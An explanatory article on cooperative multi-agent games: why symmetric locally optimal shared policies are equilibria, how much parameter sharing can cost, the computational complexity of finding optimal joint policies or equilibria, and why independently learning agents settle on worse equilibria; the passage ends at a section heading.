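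The best shared policy is an equilibrium here because the taxis are interchangeable. A symmetry of a team game is a rearrangement of the agents that leaves J unchanged, whatever policies they use. Agents that a chosen set of symmetries can move into one another's places form an orbit, and a joint policy is symmetric if all the agents in each orbit use the same policy. In the version with different permits, swapping the taxis changes J, so each taxi has its own orbit.

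A designer can respect some symmetries and ignore others. Emmons and colleagues imagine four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two next to it. The team earns 2 from each corner where guests can get both food and drink, 1 where they can get only drink, and 0 where they can get no drink. Quarter-turns of the square can move any butler to any other's corner, so respecting them means that all four share a policy. The best shared policy is to hold drink with probability 0.59, which earns about 6.6 in total on average. If the designer respects only the half-turn, only butlers at opposite corners must share a policy. One pair can then hold food and the other drink, which earns the maximum of 8.

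A game can be symmetric even when the agents and their surroundings differ. If a designer must program two taxis before knowing which one will start where, and each is equally likely to start in either place, choosing the two programs is a symmetric game. Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position in society.

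### Why a local symmetric optimum is an equilibrium

Emmons and colleagues prove that in a team game with finitely many actions, any joint policy that is locally optimal among the symmetric ones is a Nash equilibrium. In other words, if no nearby symmetric joint policy gives a higher expected reward, then no single agent can increase that reward by changing its own policy, however large the change.

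1. Suppose a symmetric joint policy is not an equilibrium, so that agent 1 can gain by changing alone. Some single action a then gives agent 1 a gain Δ > 0, because the value of a randomised policy is an average over its actions.
2. Let each of the k agents in agent 1's orbit play a with a small probability x and otherwise follow its old policy. The new joint policy is symmetric, and it is close to the old one if x is small.
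3. Exactly one of the k agents makes the switch with probability kx(1 − x)ᵏ⁻¹. By symmetry, the team gains Δ whichever agent it is.
4. Two or more agents make the switch with probability at most k(k − 1)x²/2. The team may lose in that case, but by no more than some fixed amount D.
5. J therefore changes by at least kx(1 − x)ᵏ⁻¹Δ − k(k − 1)x²D/2. The gain shrinks in proportion to x and the possible loss in proportion to x², so J rises if x is small enough. The original joint policy was not locally optimal.

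For example, suppose both taxis drive to work with probability 0.3, so that J is 1.42. If one taxi always drove to work, J would be 1.7, a gain of 0.28. If both always did, J would be 1, a loss of 0.42. Now suppose each taxi independently switches to always driving to work with probability 0.1. Exactly one taxi switches with probability 0.18, which adds 0.18 × 0.28 ≈ 0.050 to J. Both switch with probability 0.01, which subtracts 0.01 × 0.42 ≈ 0.004. J rises to about 1.466.

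The converse is false, since a symmetric equilibrium can be the worst shared policy. In a third version of the taxi game, both groups are so large that each needs two taxis, so the team earns 1 if the taxis drive to the same place and 0 otherwise. It is again an equilibrium for each taxi to flip a fair coin, but the team then earns only ½ on average, and every other shared policy earns more. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, show that the symmetric equilibria of a team game are exactly the points where J has no uphill slope within the set of symmetric joint policies. These points include local maxima and also the minimum in this example. The paper also extends the result to symmetries that rename actions as well as agents, as Emmons and colleagues had conjectured. Finding such a point can be computationally hard, even when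 the best unrestricted joint action is easy to find in the reward table.

The theorem implies that once a shared policy reaches a local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot raise the team's reward, so any improvement requires changing at least two agents. The guarantee weakens gradually if training stops a little short. If the joint policy is within δ of a symmetric local optimum in total variation, and no reward exceeds M in absolute value, no agent can gain more than 4δM by changing alone.

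Step 2 assumes that an agent can move a little probability onto any one action, and many trained policies cannot do this. For example, a robot arm's policy may choose a force from a Gaussian distribution, and changing its mean or spread shifts probability across all forces at once. In a game with many steps, the action a stands for a complete contingency plan, and agents that forget what they did earlier may be unable to mix such plans. Training may also stop at a policy that is locally optimal only among those the network can represent.

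The theorem also holds when several teams compete. If the other teams' policies are fixed, each team is playing a team game, so the same argument applies to its members. *DelAC* (2026) likewise states that a game has an equilibrium in which teammates use the same policy if each team consists of interchangeable members with a common payoff.

### An earlier result about voting

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, had already applied the same idea to elections, for the best symmetric joint policy rather than for every local optimum. A Condorcet jury theorem states that voters who want the same outcome but have different information make a better decision together, on average, than any one of them would make alone. Many versions assume that each voter votes sincerely, for whichever option their own information favours. A strategic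 voter might do otherwise, so critics asked whether the theorems still hold when voters are rational. McLennan answers that the voters are playing a team game, so the best joint policy is an equilibrium, and it does at least as well as sincere voting. If the voters are interchangeable, the same is true of the best symmetric joint policy.

Suppose three voters decide by majority between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each sees a private clue. If A is right, the clue points to A with probability 0.9, and if B is right, it points to B with probability only 0.6. One voter who follows the clue is right 75% of the time, and three who follow their clues are right 81% of the time. But a vote matters only when the other two split, which happens much more often when B is right. One voter can raise the team's success rate to 82.5% by always voting for B while the others follow their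 clues, so following the clues is not an equilibrium. The best shared policy is to follow the clue except for voting for B about 2% of the time when it points to A. With this policy the team is right about 81.05% of the time, and no voter can improve on that alone.

Agents that share a policy can also act differently if they have different private information. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, two robots want a resource that only one can use. If one is aggressive and the other cautious, the aggressive robot gets it. If both are cautious, one gets it at random, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. Each robot privately has a high or low need with equal probability, and the team earns 6 if the resource goes to a robot with high need and 4 if it goes to one with low need. The best shared policy is to be cautious when the need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when it is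 high, which earns about 5.04 on average. (Emmons and colleagues give 4.28, but two robots that are always cautious earn 5.) If the robots can use different policies, the team earns 5.25 when robot 1 is aggressive only if its need is high and robot 2 is always cautious.

### When small joint changes help

When two taxis both toss fair coins, neither can raise J by changing its policy alone, but arbitrarily small changes by both can raise it. If Auto drives to work with probability 0.6 and Mobile with probability 0.4, J rises from 1.5 to 1.52. More generally, raising one probability from ½ by ε and lowering the other by ε adds 2ε² to J. Once one taxi's probability differs from ½, the other taxi strictly prefers one destination.

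Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic. So if a locally optimal shared policy randomises, the team can improve on it through small changes that make the agents' policies differ.

- In a randomised equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between the actions it randomises over, so changing one agent's probabilities for them does not affect J. If some combination of changes by several agents does affect J, the agents can choose one that raises it, and no loss from the separate changes offsets the gain.
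- In a deterministic equilibrium, an agent that moves a small probability to another action usually lowers J in proportion to that probability. Two agents that move together may gain, but only in proportion to the product of two small probabilities, which is much smaller.

A game is non-degenerate if, in every randomised equilibrium, some combination of the agents' choices affects J and, in every deterministic equilibrium, at most one agent is indifferent between its action and another. The theorem fails without this condition. Suppose two agents each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if at least one plays a, a little more than 1 if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. Both playing a is the best shared policy, and it is deterministic. But each agent is indifferent among its actions as long as the other plays a, so J rises if one moves a small probability to b and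 the other moves a small probability to c.

In another of their examples, ten robots also choose among a, b and c. The team earns 1 if all ten play a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and 0 otherwise. Robots that share a policy cannot reliably pick out one robot to play b. Their best attempt is for each to play b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, and exactly one then plays b only about 39% of the time. Always playing a is therefore the best shared policy unless the reward for the other arrangement is above about 2.58. It is also stable, because a robot that deviates alone brings the reward to 0, and small joint changes lower the expected reward too.

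### How often the best shared policy is unstable

To see how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated games with GAMUT, a suite of test-game generators. In a "RandomGame", each combination of actions has a random reward between −100 and 100, regardless of which agent plays which action. In a "CoordinationGame", the rewards lie between 0 and 100 if all agents choose the same action and between −100 and 0 otherwise. The researchers sampled 100 games of each type for each of the 16 combinations of two to five agents and two to five actions.

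Finding the best shared policy is hard, so they approximated it by running 20 searches per game from random starting points and treating the best result as the optimum. Ten searches used SLSQP, a standard optimisation routine that improves the policy in small steps. The other ten used the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which actions that earn more than average become more common.

In the RandomGames, this optimum was randomised, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. In the CoordinationGames it was never randomised, because the best outcomes require all agents to choose the same action. The 36% comes from games with two agents and two actions. In these games, the optimum is randomised exactly when the reward for a mismatch is higher than the reward for either match, as in the taxi game with two permits. If the three rewards are independent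 draws from the same range, this happens one third of the time, which is close to the 36%.

Random rewards are a poor guide to real tasks, so the 36% to 60% range does not estimate how often shared policies are unstable in practice. The more informative result is that instability appears in the type of game where agents do better by acting differently.

The searches often stopped at an inferior local optimum, which is still an equilibrium by the theorem. The table shows the share of cases where SLSQP found the best known solution.

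| Game | Agents and actions | One run | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomGame | 2 and 2 | 92% | 100% |
| RandomGame | 5 and 5 | 31% | 91% |
| CoordinationGame | 2 and 2 | 59% | 99% |
| CoordinationGame | 5 and 5 | 25% | 92% |

The replicator dynamic did about as well. Across all sizes and both methods, a single run found the best known solution in 24% to 93% of cases, and the best of ten runs did so in at least 87%. These figures may be too favourable, since all 20 searches can miss the true optimum.

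### How much sharing can cost

A shared policy can be an equilibrium and still earn almost nothing. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-shot game with an even number n of agents, who each play 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all play 0 and the second half all play 1, or the other way round. Every other joint action earns 0. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1.

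If all agents play 0 with the same probability θ, each of the two winning joint actions has probability θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ², so

J(θ) = 2[θ(1 − θ)]ⁿᐟ²

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = ½, where it equals ¼, so the best shared policy picks each action with probability ½ and earns an expected reward of 2/2ⁿ.

| Agents | Best reward with separate policies | Best reward with a shared policy |
|---|---|---|
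| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/512, or about 0.002 |

Swapping agents within a half, or exchanging the two halves, leaves J unchanged, so all the agents belong to one orbit and the theorem applies. It is an equilibrium for every agent to toss a fair coin, because if the other nine do so, the tenth wins with probability 1/512 whether it plays 0 or 1.

The loss is so large because the game specifies which agents must play the same action. If the team won whenever exactly half of its agents played 0, regardless of which ones, ten agents tossing fair coins would win about 25% of the time. Sharing a policy would still lower the reward, but the reward would no longer shrink exponentially with the number of agents.

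Kuba and colleagues also tried parameter sharing with their own learning method on two simulated robots, one with its joints divided between two agents and the other among six. Sharing led to worse policies on both robots, and the drop in performance was larger with six agents. They note that sharing also made training noisier, so the restriction on the policies may not explain the whole drop.

In other tasks, identical behaviour does not reduce the team's reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) analyses teams whose members each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. Suppose there are two agents and two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort that any agent puts into it, the team earns ½ when both agents split their effort equally and 1 when each agent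 works only on a different task. If the score is the average effort, the team earns ½ either way.

Amir and colleagues prove that a team loses no reward by giving every agent the same plan if spreading the same effort more evenly among the agents never lowers a task's score. If spreading it more evenly always lowers the score, and the team's reward rises with every task's score, specialists earn more reward unless the best identical plan already puts everyone's whole effort into a single task. Amir and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained agents that observed little in simulated games of capture, tag and football. The advantage of separate networks disappeared as the agents' observations became richer, because agents with the same network could tell their situations apart and act differently.

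### Giving each agent a label

The simplest way to let agents that share a network act differently is to add each agent's number to its input. The shared policy then has the form σ(a | o, i), where o is the observation and i is the agent's number. Setting σ(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o) reproduces any list of separate policies π₁, …, πₙ. If the network is flexible enough, Π again contains every joint policy, including those that result when one agent changes its policy alone, so the basic proof applies.

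In the game by Kuba and colleagues, the shared rule "play 0 if your label is at most n/2, and 1 otherwise" wins for any n. In the taxi game, taxi 1 can drive to work and taxi 2 can drive home. With labels, sharing a policy no longer limits the reward the team can reach, but training may still settle on a worse equilibrium.

Labels also tie a policy to a particular team size. Designers usually encode an agent's label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that agent's position, so the list is as long as the team. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) reports that such labels make training much more stable on a fixed network but prevent the policy from working on networks of other sizes. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) describes a spectrum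 from full sharing to separate policies, with many designs in between that share only some parameters.

If a game repeats, agents can also use their own history to take different roles. Tewolde and colleagues describe two players who earn points by choosing the same colour. The players randomise until they match and then keep to that colour. Similarly, the taxis can toss coins until they drive to different places, after which each keeps its own destination. Both taxis follow the same rule without labels, but they can act differently because they remember different pasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, this rule earns about 19.1, compared with 15 for tossing coins at every step and 20 for agreeing on separate destinations from the start.

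## How hard is it to compute the best joint policy or any equilibrium?

The best joint policy of a one-shot team game is easy to find when the full reward table is available. A computer reads every entry, picks the joint action with the largest reward and tells each agent its part. That joint action is also an equilibrium, so one pass through the table solves both problems. Chu and Halpern contrast this with a result by Gilboa and Zemel for games where players' rewards differ. In those games, even deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a certain amount is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a fast method.

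The table soon becomes too long to read, however. Five agents with 10 actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Twenty such agents have 10²⁰, which would take about 3,200 years to read at a billion entries per second. People describe large games more compactly, for example by rules or by many small tables. If the reward for 20 agents is a sum of rewards from each pair, 190 tables of 100 entries describe the whole game with 19,000 numbers. Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, and when the input is a compact description, reading every joint action takes time exponential in that length.

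A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It is in NP if a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems are at least as hard, but need not be in NP. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has published a proof. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported only rumours about AI solutions in late November.

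In games with a compact description, finding the best joint policy can be hard even when finding an equilibrium is easy. Suppose each radio station in a region picks one of two channels, and the team earns 1 for each pair of neighbouring stations on different channels. Finding the best assignment is the maximum-cut problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. An equilibrium is easy to find, because if every station picks its channel by tossing a fair coin, no station can raise the team's reward by changing its own policy alone. Four stations in a ring earn 2 on average this way, but 4 if they alternate channels.

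### Agents that see different things

Private information makes the best joint policy hard to find even when there are only two agents and each acts once. Chu and Halpern prove this with a game built from a logical formula, such as "(z₁ or not z₂ or z₃) and (z₂ or z₄ or not z₁)", where each bracket is a clause with three terms. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

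1. Chance picks a clause and one of its three terms, with equal probability for each combination.
2. Agent 1 sees only the variable in that term and answers "true" or "false". Its policy therefore assigns a value to every variable.
3. Agent 2 sees only the clause and picks one of its three terms.
4. The team earns 3 if agent 2 picks the same term as chance and agent 1's answer makes that term true. Otherwise it earns 0.
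5. For each clause, agent 2 matches chance one time in three, so the clause is worth 1 on average if agent 2's term is true and 0 if it is false.

When agent 2 responds optimally, J equals the share of clauses that agent 1's values make true. J can reach 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding the best joint policy would also solve 3SAT quickly. With 20 clauses, chance has only 60 possible moves, but agent 2 has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic policies.

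Chu and Halpern add that it is also hard to get within a fixed fraction of the optimum. In this game, the difficulty depends on the fraction. If the three variables in each clause are different, it is easy to find values that make at least seven eighths of the clauses true, but Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed amount more is NP-hard.

Computing the best joint policy is hard only when the game has both chance moves and private information. If chance makes no move, the agents can look through the outcomes for the best one. If both agents see chance's move, they can choose the best joint action for each case separately.

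Tsitsiklis and Athans's *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (1985) identifies more precisely which cases are tractable. It starts with silent coordination, in which each combination of observations has a list of acceptable joint decisions, and the agents need rules that always produce one without communicating. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's earlier *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, this problem is in P when two agents have two decisions each, and NP-complete when one of them has three. Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that it is also NP-complete for three agents with two decisions each.

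Finding the joint policy with the best average result is NP-hard even for two agents with two possible decisions each. The CHSH game has this form. An algorithm can quickly check whether any joint policy wins such a game every time, but finding how often the best one wins is hard when each agent has many possible observations.

The problem is easier when the observations have certain structures. Suppose two sensors each send one bit to a centre, which uses the bits to decide between two hypotheses. If the sensors' errors are independent under each hypothesis, the best rule for each sensor is a threshold on how strongly its reading favours one hypothesis. With 20 possible readings per sensor, this leaves 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of rules to compare instead of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Without independence, the problem is NP-complete, even when the two readings together would always reveal the truth.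 Silent coordination between two agents is also in P if their observations are numbers that always lie within a fixed distance of each other, such as readings from two thermometers in one room.

Tsitsiklis and Athans argue that the problem is hard because an equilibrium need not be optimal. Finding an equilibrium may be relatively easy, but outside the teams that Radner's theorem covers, no simple test shows whether it is optimal.

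### Decisions over many steps

In a Dec-POMDP, where agents act repeatedly on private observations, the best joint policy is harder still to compute. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that, for two or more agents, deciding whether a joint policy can achieve a given total reward over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Because NEXP provably contains problems outside P, no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

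The proof uses a puzzle about covering an n × n grid with square tiles, where rules specify which tile types may be neighbours and which type goes in the top left corner.

1. The environment secretly picks two grid positions and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its position.
3. The team loses 1 if the two choices could not belong to the same valid tiling. For example, the agents must name the same type if their positions are identical, and compatible types if the positions are adjacent.
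4. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the team can always avoid the loss only if both agents have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

For n = 1,024, the game lasts about 40 steps, but each agent's policy must cover 1,048,576 positions. If the agents could pool their observations, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

The difficulty depends on what the agents can see, share and influence:

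| Situation, over a limited number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent has partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents have private observations and communicate freely | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents have private observations and cannot communicate | NEXP-complete |
| The same, but the agents' observations together reveal the state, and no agent affects another's observations or part of the state | NP-complete |
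| The same again, with one shared goal state and uniform costs | P-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are again the hardest in their class. The result for free communication comes from *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, and the last two rows come from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011).

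Communication matters because agents who share everything they see can act as a single agent with partial observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that without communication the problem is NEXP-complete for three agents, even when their observations together reveal the state. The later journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* extends the hardness result to two agents.

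### Finding any equilibrium

An agent or designer might settle for any equilibrium, good or bad. Every finite game has one, and an algorithm can check a proposed one quickly. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that a search problem with these two properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. Complexity theorists instead classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist.

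- PPAD contains problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point argument like Nash's. Finding an equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, even with two players.
- PLS contains problems that a series of improving steps between discrete options must eventually solve. For example, stations that switch channels one at a time, whenever this raises J, must end at a deterministic equilibrium.
- CLS, short for continuous local search, contains problems that one can solve by following a smooth function uphill until it stops rising. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced this class in 2011, and Fearnley and colleagues later proved that it consists of exactly the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS.

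Finding an equilibrium of a team game belongs to CLS because J itself can serve as the smooth function.

1. Start with any joint policy and move every agent's probabilities a little in the direction that raises J fastest.
2. Repeat until no small change raises J noticeably. This must happen eventually, because J has a maximum.
3. J is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so an agent that cannot gain from a small change cannot gain from a large one. The stopping point is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

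Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete in games where the reward is a sum of rewards from groups of five agents. In their construction, each agent receives only the rewards of its own groups. They note that giving every agent the total reward leaves the equilibria of this potential game unchanged, so the result covers team games.

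Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, show that finding an equilibrium remains hard even when agents interact only in pairs and have two actions each. Each link in the network has a two-by-two table of common rewards, so a hundred agents need at most 4,950 tables, although they have 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions. The radio game belongs to this class, but its coin-toss equilibrium depends on its particular reward table, and no such shortcut is known for the whole class.

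The proof starts from the problem of finding a point where a quadratic function has no downhill direction, which was already known to be CLS-complete. A quadratic function can contain squares such as z², but J in a pairwise game cannot, because no agent plays against itself. Anagnostides and colleagues replace z² with a product xy, where two agents hold copies of z, and add control agents because the copies may differ. If any control agent randomises at an equilibrium, its copies must be equal and give a solution. If none does, their deterministic choices encode a solution in a different way.

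CLS-completeness is strong evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm only when the answer must be very precise. Ghosh and Hollender note that, for two agents with a shared policy, following the slope finds an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. That is manageable for ε = 0.01, but each extra binary digit of precision doubles 1/ε, so 100 digits are out of reach. A designer who accepts small errors can therefore find an approximate equilibrium, though it may be a poor one.

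All these results concern the worst case. Babichenko and Rubinstein's hard games need some rewards to be exponentially smaller than others, which few practical tasks require. Babichenko and Rubinstein point to research on pairwise team games with small random changes to the rewards, because such changes can remove the fine-tuning that makes some games hard. Chu and Halpern note that people have solved many practical examples of NP-complete problems.

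### When agents must share a policy

If all agents must use the same policy, an equilibrium is no longer easy to find, even with the full table. The largest entry may require the agents to take different actions, as when two taxis should drive to different places. Ghosh and Hollender proved that finding an equilibrium in which both agents use the same policy is CLS-complete for two agents, even with the table written out. Tewolde and colleagues independently proved this for five. Because a shared policy plays against itself, J contains squared terms, which are absent from pairwise games with separate policies.

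Local improvement among shared policies still leads to an equilibrium, by the theorem of Emmons and colleagues, but finding the best shared policy is NP-hard, even for two agents. Suppose each agent must name a member of a club, and they earn 1 if they name two different people who are friends. If k members are all friends with one another, and both agents name one of them at random, they earn 1 − 1/k on average. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the best shared policy is to do this with the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find. An equilibrium is easy to find here, because the agents can start with one pair of friends and add mutual friends until nobody else fits. But if that pair has no mutual friends, the agents stay at ½, even if a group of ten would earn 0.9.

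Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem becomes tractable when a game has so many symmetries that only a few probabilities remain to be chosen. In one example, two players earn 10 if both choose red and 12 if both choose the same one of three other colours. If they cannot tell the three colours apart, they must give them equal probability. If each player chooses red with probability r, the expected payoff is J = 10r² + 4(1 − r)², which is highest when both always choose red.

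Adding an opponent can also make it hard to compute an equilibrium from a small payoff table. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding an approximate equilibrium to high precision is CLS-complete for two teammates facing one adversary who gains whatever they lose. In the construction, the adversary penalizes the teammates for acting differently, so they face the same problem as two agents who must share a policy.

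## Why do agents that learn separately settle on worse equilibria?

Computing the best joint policy in advance is often infeasible, so designers let agents learn by trial and error. Agents that learn separately can miss the best equilibrium even in games with only nine outcomes. Average rewards may mislead them, their partners' behavior keeps changing, they may all adjust at once, and the shared reward combines everyone's contributions.

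The simplest method for studying these problems is Q-learning. When agents repeat a one-shot game, each keeps a number Q(a) for each of its own actions, which estimates the reward that the action brings. After playing a and receiving reward r, the agent updates

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent mostly plays the action with the highest Q and sometimes explores by playing another. Claus and Boutilier call an agent that does this without regard to the others an independent learner. If α is small, Q(a) stays close to the average reward of a against whatever the other agents are currently doing.

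### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has two agents with three actions each:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both playing A is the best equilibrium, and both playing B is a worse one. Both playing C is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, work out what agent 1 earns on average against a partner who picks at random. The same sum for agent 2 uses the columns:

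| Average against a random partner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Claus and Boutilier's learners play action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). The temperature T starts at 10,000, which makes all actions almost equally likely, and then falls, so that the agents increasingly play the action that looks best. In the climbing game, learning takes this course:

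1. While T is high, both agents choose almost at random. C has the highest average for each of them.
2. As T falls, both settle on C and earn 5.
3. Against C, agent 1 earns 0 with A, 6 with B and 5 with C. Its occasional exploration reveals this, and it switches to B. The team earns 6.
4. Against B, agent 2 earns −30 with A, 7 with B and 6 with C. It switches to B, and the team earns 7.
5. Neither agent can now gain alone. An agent that tries A while the other plays B brings the reward down from 7 to −30.

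Agent 1 would have preferred A at the start only if agent 2 had played A more than about 61% of the time and split the rest equally between B and C. Agent 2's learning does not move it towards such a policy, because A looks bad to both agents for the same reason.

Seeing the partner's actions helps surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which keep a Q-value for every joint action and estimate the partner's policy from how often it has played each action. This kind of agent can learn that (A, A) gives a reward of 11. But it chooses its own action by averaging the joint values over its beliefs about the partner, which gives each action roughly the value that an independent learner would have learned directly.

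Beliefs built on long experience also change slowly. At step 4, a joint-action learner in agent 2's place moves from C to B only once it believes that agent 1 plays B with probability above 5/6. If it has seen agent 1 play C 100 times, it must see B more than 500 times before it switches. Claus and Boutilier found in early tests that basing beliefs only on recent play helped.

### Relative overgeneralisation

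Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe the general pattern, which researchers call relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer their part of a worse equilibrium because it does better than their part of the best one when they pair it with arbitrary actions of the others. Their example contains no penalties at all:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
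|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Action A earns an average of 3.33 against a partner that acts at random, while B earns 3.67 and C earns 4.33. Learners that choose actions by their average reward therefore tend towards (C, C) and earn 7 instead of 10.

Wei and Luke write that the effect requires at least three actions per agent, which is true for two agents. With two actions each, the better of two strict equilibria is also risk-dominant, so a random partner cannot make both agents prefer the worse one. With three agents, two actions are enough. For example, if the team earns 10 when all three play A, 0 when two do, 6 when one does and 7 when none does, A averages 4 against random partners and B averages 4.75.

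In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two agents each choose A, B or C. Both earn 10 if they both play A or both play C, 2 if they both play B, and k, which is zero or negative, if one plays A and the other C. Every other combination earns 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B has the highest average when k is below −8. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier consider convergence to (B, B) virtually certain. In their 100 trials for each penalty, the learners reached one of the best equilibria, (A, A) or (C, C), more often when k was closer to 0.

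More data does not correct the error, because the averages accurately measure how well an action does with a partner who is still exploring. The best joint policy depends instead on how well the action does with a partner who plays the matching action.

### Partners that keep changing

The standard proofs that Q-learning finds an agent's best policy assume that rewards and transitions follow fixed probabilities. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so that environment changes as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. In the 10/7/0 game, for example, agent 1 may learn that B is best while agent 2 plays A 30% of the time, but that is no longer true once agent 2 plays A half the time.

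An independent learner whose reward suddenly drops cannot tell whether a partner has changed its policy, a partner is exploring, or the game itself is random. Matignon and colleagues point out that exploration becomes harder to ignore in large teams. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 this is 19% with two agents, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. When agents mistake each other's exploration for new policies and adapt to it, they create further changes for the others to react to.

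Exploration can even make the best joint policy worse for each agent to follow than a safer alternative. Suppose each agent can do its part of a job or call the job off. If anyone calls it off, the team earns 1. Otherwise it earns 10 if everyone does their part and loses 30 if anyone makes a wrong move. While learning, each agent explores by making a wrong move 5% of the time. If the other agents do their part except when exploring, an agent that does its own part earns 40 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ − 30 on average in a team of n. That is 8 for two agents and about 2.6 for five, but only 0.95 for six, which is less than the 1 it would earn by calling the job off. With 1% exploration, doing the job remains better for teams of up to 26 agents, but the agents take longer to discover good actions.

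Separate learners still often reach an equilibrium. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, give two reasons: an agent can choose the right action without having exact values, and an equilibrium reinforces itself once the agents reach it. Claus and Boutilier argue that their learners almost surely end in some equilibrium if exploration fades at a suitable rate. But as exploration fades, the agents take longer to leave a bad joint action, because each one experiments less often and two are less likely to experiment at the same moment.

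### Switching at the same moment

Agents can also fail to settle when each makes a sensible change. Suppose agent 1 in the 10/7/0 game starts with A and agent 2 with B, and in every round both switch to the best response to the other's last action. Agent 1 moves to B and agent 2 to A, and in the next round they swap back. They earn 0 in every round, although either agent could end the cycle by keeping its action while the other switches.

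If the agents take turns, the first switch produces a match. If each agent instead switches at random with probability ½, exactly one of them switches half the time, so the mismatch lasts one more round on average.

Memory also breaks this cycle. Suppose each agent plays the best response to the average of its partner's past actions, a rule called fictitious play. After two rounds, each has seen A once and B once. A is the best response to a partner who plays A half the time, so both play A from the third round on. If both matches gave a reward of 10, the agents would be indifferent after two rounds. If agent 1 then always broke ties in favour of A and agent 2 in favour of B, they would never match. Claus and Boutilier avoid this by assuming that agents break ties at random.

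Another approach is to make agents learn at different speeds. Under a rule called "win or learn fast", an agent changes its policy slowly when it is earning more than its average past policy would, and quickly when it is earning less. Fulda and Ventura explain that this keeps some agents' policies nearly fixed while the others adapt to them.

### One reward for the whole team

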